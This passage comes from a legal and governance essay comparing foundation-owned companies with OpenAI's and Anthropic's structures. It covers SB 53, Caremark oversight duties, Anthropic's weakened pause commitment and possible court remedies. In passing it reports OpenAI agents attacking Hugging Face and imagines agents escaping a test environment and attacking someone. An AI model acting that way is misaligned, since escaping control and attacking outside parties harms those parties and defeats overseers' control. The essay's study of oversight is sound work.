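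The Danish Business Authority appears to have played no part in the change of board. Neither the company's announcements nor Gronholt-Pedersen's report mentions the authority. The Act probably did not require its approval, because voting for a new board is an ordinary use of shares and did not threaten the foundation's existence or change its statutes. Under the Act, a foundation's chair cannot be an executive of a company the foundation controls unless the authority makes an exception, but he can chair that company's board. The same rule would let Bret Taylor chair both of OpenAI's boards.

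Majken Schultz, who chairs the foundation that controls the brewer Carlsberg, said the dispute had confirmed that her foundation should do the opposite. She told Kongskov (2026), in *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*, that a foundation should have advisers ready for a crisis and make sure the company understands any "red lines" the foundation has.

OpenAI's nonprofit could learn from both foundations. The Novo Nordisk Foundation showed that an owner with enough votes can replace most of a large company's board in under four weeks. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but had to take him back within a week. But the Novo Nordisk Foundation was trying to improve sales and the share price, which investors and staff accept much more easily than a delay for safety. Schultz's advice fits a safety mission better, because a company that knows the red lines in advance is less likely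 to be surprised when its owner enforces them.

### Why Bosch separates money from votes

The Robert Bosch Stiftung (*Stiftung* means foundation) holds about 94 percent of the shares in Robert Bosch GmbH, the parent company of the Bosch group, and is funded by the dividends. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Transparency* reports that the foundation has transferred its voting rights to a trust partnership, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020) reports that the founder's family arranged to transfer its 7.4 percent stake to nonprofit bodies but keep 0.001 percent of the shares, with about 7 percent of the votes. The family therefore has more voting power than the foundation.

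According to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution*, the split exists because the Stiftung is a charity and does not take part in running a business. Having no votes lets it work for the common good without calling into question how Bosch makes its money, as the Bosch executive Hans Merkle put it in 1972. German tax law is another reason, because a charity that actually manages a company risks being taxed as a business.

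The trust partnership, by contrast, has most of the votes but no claim on profits. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also has votes but no claim on profits. Bosch says the partnership's task is to safeguard the company's long-term existence and especially its financial independence, while Anthropic's trustees must also consider the people whom the company might harm.

OpenAI's nonprofit has both the shares and the votes, so delaying a model could cost it money. Copying Bosch would remove that conflict of interest by giving the votes to people with no stake in the share price. The charity could then no longer stop a release, and the new voting body would fill that role only if it had the same mission and someone enforced it.

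### Who supervises the Stiftung

Despite its name, the Robert Bosch Stiftung is a charitable limited liability company (GmbH), not a foundation in the legal sense. Germany's states supervise foundations that they have recognized under the civil code, so the Stiftung falls outside that supervision. Under company law, the members of a GmbH can amend its articles, normally by a three-quarters majority, without a foundation regulator's approval.

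The tax office is the Stiftung's main public supervisor in practice. The Stiftung's transparency page names the Stuttgart tax office and lists its latest exemption from corporation tax, issued in early 2023 for 2021, but mentions no foundation authority. A tax office checks, usually afterward, whether a charity has followed its charitable purposes and spent its money on them. Losing the exemption would be very expensive for the Stiftung, so the threat is serious. But the tax office does not choose directors, and it has little reason to ask how Bosch makes its brakes or power tools.

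OpenAI's nonprofit could also lose its tax exemption, but that threat would be poorly suited to a safety dispute because revoking the exemption would leave the charity with less money without making any model safer.

### Do foundation-owned companies do better?

Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied foundation-owned companies since the 1990s. In 2004 he and Caspar Rose compared listed Danish companies and found that those owned by foundations did no worse than others in profitability or risk-adjusted stock returns. This surprised economists who thought a company needs owners with their own money at stake. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and three colleagues found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. A widely quoted estimate from this research is that about 60 percent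 of them last 40 years, compared with about 10 percent of other companies.

The gap in survival probably exaggerates how much foundations help companies survive. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so businesses that fail early are counted among the other companies. Founders may also choose a foundation only when the company can grow without much money from outside investors. A fairer test would compare companies of the same age, size and industry, but even that could not account for everything founders knew when deciding whether to use a foundation.

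Henry Hansmann and Thomsen avoided part of this problem in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013) by comparing foundation-owned companies with one another. They studied 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and measured how separate each foundation's leadership was from its company's, for example by checking whether the same people sat on both boards. The companies performed better where the separation was greater. Part of the reason could be that successful companies find it easier to attract independent directors.

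The result still counts against OpenAI's overlapping boards and Sørensen's two positions. But all these studies measure profits, borrowing and survival, and a company can last a century while harming people outside it. None of them tests whether foundation owners make companies more careful with dangerous products.

### A Danish regulator for OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit answers to two elected attorneys general. The Danish regulator's powers come from a statute and are stronger on several points:

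| | Danish Business Authority | California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Getting information | Orders backed by daily or weekly fines, and reports from auditors | Meetings and information under the MOU, and subpoenas that a judge can enforce |
| Removing a director | Can do it directly, subject to appeal | Must ask a court, for fraud or gross abuse of authority |
| Changing the purpose | Must approve it | Gets 21 days' notice if the PBC's mission changes; the MOU's list leaves out the nonprofit's |
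| Giving up control of the company | Must approve it under the Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles | Gets 21 days' notice |
| Ending the arrangement | Only parliament can change the Act | The parties can end the MOU by agreement, though other charity powers remain |

These differences would matter most if the OpenAI Foundation wanted to loosen its own obligations. Under Danish rules it would need permission first, and the regulator could refuse without going to court, whereas California's attorney general would have to persuade a judge to block the change.

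The Danish rules would help much less with a decision to release a model. Suppose OpenAI's nonprofit had been a Danish foundation when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The authority could have hired AI experts to investigate at the nonprofit's expense and required the nonprofit's directors to explain what they knew about the tests. But it could have ordered changes only if it found that the board had broken the law or the nonprofit's statutes. A purpose as broad as benefiting all of humanity would be no easier for a Danish official to apply than for a Delaware judge.

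The regulator of Novo Nordisk's foundation does not face this problem. The foundation's purposes concern who owns the companies and where the money goes, and an agency can check both from documents. The purposes do not cover how to make a drug safe, because medicines regulators review the evidence before a drug goes on sale. No comparable agency has to approve an AI model in the United States, so OpenAI's mission has to cover safety.

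A permanent regulator could still gain experience that is hard for an attorney general's office to build while it oversees thousands of other charities. Its staff could compare incidents from year to year and learn which questions a company avoids. But the Danish agency's expertise is in accounts, conflicts of interest and statutes. An American version would need engineers as well as lawyers to judge safety decisions. The organization's purpose would also have to be specific enough for them to tell when a board had violated it.

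## Whether breaking a safety framework breaches the legal purpose

A safety framework is the most specific account either company gives of what its purpose requires. A judge can't tell from a promise to benefit humanity whether a release was too risky, but a published policy can name a dangerous ability, a threshold, and the safeguards a model needs before release. No court appears to have decided whether disregarding such a policy breaches a company's charitable purpose or its directors' balancing duty. The California Department of Justice accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies before the Hugging Face attack, but only as part of a claim that the company misled the public.

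Whether a company breaches its legal purpose depends largely on how it falls short. It can break a framework that is still in force, for example by releasing a model without a promised safeguard. It can weaken the framework and then obey the weaker version. Or it can follow a framework that was never strict enough. The danger to the public may be the same in each case, but the first is the easiest to challenge because the company also contradicts its own current rules.

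### Using the framework to interpret the purpose

When a new model is ready, someone at OpenAI has to decide what "benefits all of humanity" requires. A safety framework records part of that decision before anyone knows how much money a particular release would bring in. If it provides that a model above some threshold is too dangerous to release without certain safeguards, directors who approve its release without them are acting against the organization's own view of what its purpose requires. A judge can see that contradiction without deciding how dangerous the model is.

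A published safety threshold would help a plaintiff who has to show a "palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's aims under *Oberly v. Kirby*. Such a threat is normally hard to show before any harm has happened, but a test result above the threshold shows one by a standard the company chose.

The MOU also makes it easier to argue that breaking a safety framework breaches OpenAI Group's legal purpose. On safety questions, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, so they could not defend a missing safeguard by pointing to the revenue from an early launch. Anthropic's directors could, because section 365 requires them to weigh stockholders' financial interests. If Anthropic broke its framework, that might show only that the directors gave those interests more weight than usual.

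OpenAI's directors would still have several answers. The mission is broad enough to include a model's benefits, so a director could argue that a three-month delay would hold up medical research, or that a release would keep a less careful rival from taking the lead. A framework is also a general policy, written months earlier by people who had not seen this model, and directors are allowed to change their minds when they learn something new.

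The argument about rivals is too broad, since it would excuse omitting almost any safeguard. A skeptical judge could ask why the company had to omit this one and whether anyone made the argument before the release. But the business judgment rule would normally keep a judge from reaching those questions.

Frameworks also give a lot of discretion to the people who apply them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". If a plaintiff claimed that Anthropic had broken the policy, the company could reply that the person authorized to interpret it had concluded otherwise.

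Who adopted the framework also matters. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy, so the text is decent evidence of what the directors thought. A policy approved only by executives would be much weaker evidence of the directors' views.

Breaking a safety framework is good evidence that a company breached its legal purpose, but it probably isn't enough on its own to win a case. A plaintiff would have a stronger case if another law required the company to follow the framework, or if she could prove that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

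### SB 53 makes some frameworks binding

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It applies in full to developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets its thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively internally.

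A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to collect. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. For a company worth $852 billion, a $1 million fine is like a fine of a little over $1 for someone worth $1 million.

The effect on directors' duties could matter more than the $1 million penalty. Directors of a Delaware corporation may not knowingly cause it to break the law, even if they expect the company to profit, so they can't treat the penalty as a fee for releasing a model early. Before SB 53, a director could argue that departing from a voluntary policy served the mission. The same departure might now be illegal, and Delaware law doesn't let directors knowingly break the law to serve the mission.

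Companies can avoid much of this by choosing what to put in the binding document. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes and a separate, more demanding Preparedness Framework. Anthropic likewise calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53 through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Bonta could object that the voluntary policies are also frameworks under the statute, whatever their titles, because they contain "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks. The companies would answer that the law requires them to have a framework and comply with it, and that they do both. Bonta's reading is plausible, but he would have to litigate it.

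The statute also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a model escaping control, or certain crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. SB 53 therefore does not enforce a promise to protect users from smaller harms.

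The law also does little to stop a company from weakening its framework. After a material change, a developer has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, which does not have to be a good one. The developer could apparently weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later.

A framework that was too weak from the start is even harder to challenge under SB 53, because the statute lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets almost no minimum standards for them. A developer that honestly described lax thresholds and then followed them would comply.

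SB 53 improves the evidence available to an attorney general. It protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to report problems internally. They must share these reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with anyone accused in the report. Directors who receive the reports will find it difficult to claim later that they were unaware of the problems.

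### When directors ignore a warning

A *Caremark* claim, named after a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, depends largely on what directors knew. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious legal and operational risks to them, and then to monitor it. Those who make no attempt, or who knowingly ignore the reports, act in bad faith and breach their duty of loyalty.

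*Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) applied this rule to Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, laid off more than a third of its workers and had to accept an investment that diluted its stockholders, one of whom sued.

Inspectors had found problems at Blue Bell's plants since 2009, including condensation dripping into cartons. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew, but according to the complaint the board did not. It had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss the subject, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case, reasoning that the plaintiff's real complaint was about how well the company's controls had worked. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. Blue Bell made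 a single product that had to be safe to eat, so a board with no system of its own for monitoring food safety could have acted in bad faith. Managers sometimes chose to mention food safety to the board, but the court wrote, as quoted by JD Supra, that *Caremark* "would be a chimera" if a company could leave such reports to managers' discretion.

Blue Bell's situation is fairly close to an AI developer's. Federal rules required Blue Bell to have a written food safety plan, much as SB 53 requires a written framework. Like Blue Bell, OpenAI and Anthropic depend on one kind of product, and a serious accident could damage either company as badly as listeria damaged Blue Bell.

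A *Caremark* claim has practical advantages over a claim about the balancing duty. The 2% minimum presumably would not apply, and directors who acted in bad faith could owe damages. Delaware's attorney general could make a similar argument about the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit.

Such claims rarely succeed, however. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeats the courts' description of *Caremark* as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". In *Marchand*, the court decided only that the case could go ahead, and it had to assume that the plaintiff's allegations were true.

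Boeing's directors won a more recent case. After two crashes of its 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed hundreds of people, the company created a safety committee of independent directors, and managers began to present safety risks at every board meeting. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing jet in midair. Stockholders accused the directors of ignoring years of warnings about manufacturing. Wachtell Lipton (2026) reports that the Court of Chancery dismissed the claims on 13 August 2026. Even gross negligence would not have made the directors liable, because directors "must know that they were not discharging their fiduciary obligations". The court would count a report of a manufacturing risk as a warning only if it was "sufficiently similar" to what later went wrong.

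OpenAI and Anthropic look more like Boeing than Blue Bell, because a plaintiff could hardly say that either board had no system for overseeing safety. OpenAI's nonprofit has a Safety and Security Committee. Under Anthropic's policy, the board receives every report on the risks of the company's models, and a quarterly update on employees' complaints that the company has not followed the policy.

She would have to show that the system worked and the directors disregarded it. General warnings that AI is dangerous would not be similar enough to any particular accident. A report that agents had escaped from a test environment would be similar enough if the board received it but left the environment as it was, and agents later escaped and attacked somebody. A memo that a model lacked a safeguard required by the company's SB 53 framework would be even better evidence, because directors who read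 it and then approved the release would have known the release was unlawful.

*Caremark* is much less useful against a board that openly weakens a framework and gives reasons, because the directors are clearly paying attention. It could apply to an inadequate framework only if the framework had so little content that the company had no real system for monitoring its most serious risks.

### A release above OpenAI's own threshold

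In its safety framework, OpenAI promises to have certain safeguards in place before it releases a model above a threshold for cyberattack ability. Suppose a new model tests above that threshold, but the safeguards will not be ready for two months. A rival is about to launch a similar model, so OpenAI releases its own without the safeguards and does not amend the framework.

Attorney General Bonta would be the best-placed plaintiff. If the safety promise appears in the document OpenAI publishes under SB 53, he would have to prove only what OpenAI promised and that it released the model without keeping the promise. He would not need to examine anyone's motives. SB 53 leaves other remedies in place, so he could also sue over the release as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law and ask for an order withdrawing the model.

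If the promise appears only in the Preparedness Framework, Bonta would probably have to rely on the MOU, the charitable purpose, and what the Safety and Security Committee knew. If executives released the model without telling the committee, they would have bypassed its right to approve safety decisions. Bonta could ask a judge to order the nonprofit to enforce that right.

The case would be harder if the committee had seen the test results and let the release go ahead. California Attorney General Bonta could argue that his MOU treats the company's risk thresholds as a minimum, because it lets the committee demand more than they require. That is a sensible reading, but the MOU does not expressly forbid the committee from accepting less.

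Otherwise, the outcome would depend on the committee's records. If its minutes showed that members had studied the missing safeguards and concluded that the rival's model would do more harm without competition from OpenAI's, a judge would probably defer to them, even if their reasoning was weak. If emails showed them discussing quarterly revenue or the price of a stock offering, Bonta would have good evidence that they had considered something other than the mission. If there were no minutes, the directors would struggle to prove that they had informed themselves.

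Jennings could bring the charity claim in Delaware, but she would have the same difficulty with the committee's reasons.

A stockholder could try a *Caremark* claim against the PBC's directors if they knew the release violated SB 53. Because any damages would go to the company, she would need to show that the company had lost something, such as the cost of settling with victims of a cyberattack. If the release was profitable and harmed nobody, there would be almost nothing to recover.

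A plaintiff would also have to show that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. In *Marchand*, the plaintiff needed to cast doubt on the impartiality of eight directors, and the Court of Chancery found reason to doubt only seven. The Supreme Court added an eighth, a retired finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family. The family had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a university building after him. OpenAI's critics have already pointed to several directors with commercial ties to the company, and a plaintiff would look closely at those ties.

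Bonta would therefore have a good chance of proving a violation of SB 53 if the broken promise was in the safety framework that the law requires the company to publish. I expect a claim based on the legal purpose alone would succeed only if the records were missing or embarrassing.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 tests what the law does about a framework that a company weakens openly.

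The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy stated that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. This commitment applied regardless of what other developers did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it as covering both development and deployment. In 2024, Anthropic summarized it in its list of changes as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

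Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plans include a safety roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals and not "hard commitments".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has built or is about to build a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until there is a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether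 these conditions apply, and a plaintiff would have even less information.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. Governments had acted slowly, and some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND, a research organization, had reported that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the future safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

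Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. The moral complaint has force, because a promise to pause means little if the company can withdraw it before it becomes hard to keep. Legally, though, Anthropic does not appear to have broken the old policy while it was in force, because it amended the policy before reaching the levels it thought it could not manage.

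Only stockholders with large enough holdings could challenge the amendment under the balancing duty, and they must have owned shares in February 2026 to sue on the company's behalf. That rules out everyone who first invested through the November listing and leaves mostly employees, founders and early investors.

She would claim that the directors gave up the company's most important safety promise without properly weighing the public benefit. She would then face the tests in section 365(b). The policy requires the board to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving a change. If the board did so, and read roughly what Anthropic published, it was informed. Owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict. Sensible people make the argument about competitors, even if others find it self-serving.

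A plaintiff who claimed that breaking a safety framework breached the legal purpose would almost certainly lose. If she won, a judge might order the board to reconsider, and the board could reach the same decision and document it better.

SB 53 would not help either. Even if the Responsible Scaling Policy counted as a framework under that law, Anthropic would have met the law's 30-day deadline for publishing changes, because it published the new version and its reasons on the day the version took effect.

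The episode shows the weakness of using a framework to interpret a purpose. Anthropic's certificate commits it to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In 2023 the company thought this commitment required a promise to pause, and in 2026 it thought the same words were compatible with dropping the promise. The purpose can support both positions, so if a judge relies on the framework to interpret it, its meaning will change whenever the board amends the framework.

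Some procedural promises in version 3.0 are firmer. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead mainly because other companies' models are just as dangerous, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. That gives the trustees something like a veto in the situation the new policy was written for, although the board can amend this rule too. Anthropic had already issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May, according to its own list. A stockholder who could show that the company had skipped one of these approvals would have useful evidence that its directors were uninformed.

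### The November statement

The change came up again when Anthropic went public. On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced an open letter, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They write that the company uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". More than 1,000 people had signed within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026).

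The signers include the legal scholars Laurence Tribe, Lawrence Lessig and Katharina Pistor. Another is Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate in economics who, with Luigi Zingales, coined the term "amoral drift" for the way market pressure wears down a company's social commitments. Some other signers, such as a co-founder of Hugging Face, have commercial interests in AI.

Anthropic announced the February change with a long explanation, so it is unfair to say the company made it "quietly". The accusation of racing has better support. Mowshowitz interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself.

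The statement is not a legal complaint and does not mention the balancing duty. Its part about branding comes closest to a legal claim and resembles California's deception claim against OpenAI. Bonta would have to find a particular statement that was misleading when Anthropic made it. That is harder once a company has publicly given up a promise, at least for anything it says afterward. A claim based on the promise to pause would be stronger if internal documents showed that Anthropic never meant to keep it.

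Investors are in a similar position. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports experts' view that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society, and cites Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Investors who knew about this leeway from the prospectus can't easily say later that Anthropic misled them.

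### What a judge could order

A plaintiff who proved a breach would still have to ask for something a court can give. The main possibilities are these:

| Remedy | Who could seek it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty under SB 53 | California's attorney general | At most $1 million per violation |
| Injunction | An attorney general, or a stockholder who qualifies to sue | The judge must say exactly what the company has to do |
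| Removal of directors | For OpenAI's nonprofit, California's attorney general | He must prove fraud or gross abuse of authority |
| Repayment | An attorney general for the charity, or a stockholder for the company | Directors usually owe money only for disloyalty or bad faith, and someone must measure the loss |

Repayment is a better remedy for diverting a charitable gift than for releasing an AI model carelessly. If directors sold a charity's property too cheaply, a judge could make them restore the difference. A release without safeguards, however, may make both OpenAI and its nonprofit richer, while the people it endangers are outside both organizations. A judge could take the company's profits from the release under consumer law, but someone would have to work out how much of the revenue came from launching two months early.

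Directors are more likely to be removed without a judge than by one. OpenAI's nonprofit can dismiss the PBC's directors, and Anthropic's trust can dismiss three of the company's seven directors. To remove a fourth, the trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Ortutay reports the founders are likely to control.

New directors would also face the same pressures as the old ones. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that employees and suppliers who own stock in an AI company are the people most able to push it toward profit, because it cannot function without them. They would still be there after the board changed. The chapter suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. A judge would be unlikely to impose such a pay scheme, but an attorney general could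 ask for one in a settlement.

The remaining remedy is an injunction, which a safety advocate would most want. Courts punish people who disobey an injunction, so it has to be clear enough for them to know what would violate it. An order to follow a safety framework is not clear enough if the framework calls for "adequate" safeguards or a "strong argument" that a model is safe. Anthropic itself warns that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

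A lawsuit would also move more slowly than the technology. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to determine whether its models made biological weapons easier to build, and found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Experts in a lawsuit could likewise spend a year arguing over a model the company had already replaced.

If a judge ordered OpenAI to follow its safety framework, OpenAI could simply change the framework. The judge could forbid changes, but that might force the company to keep running tests that no longer detect anything useful. She could instead require the court's permission for each change, but she would then be doing a regulator's job without technical staff.

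Orders about procedure avoid most of these problems. A judge could forbid a release until the Safety and Security Committee had received the test results, voted, and written down its reasons, and could appoint an outside monitor to check. Anthropic already plans to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy, but not whether its decisions were good. A procedural order would have the same limit, since a committee can complete every step and still approve a dangerous model.

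A few technical promises are precise enough to enforce directly. For example, Anthropic says it will keep running classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. If Anthropic switched them off while still promising to use them, a judge could order it to switch them back on, and an engineer could confirm within a day that the company had complied.
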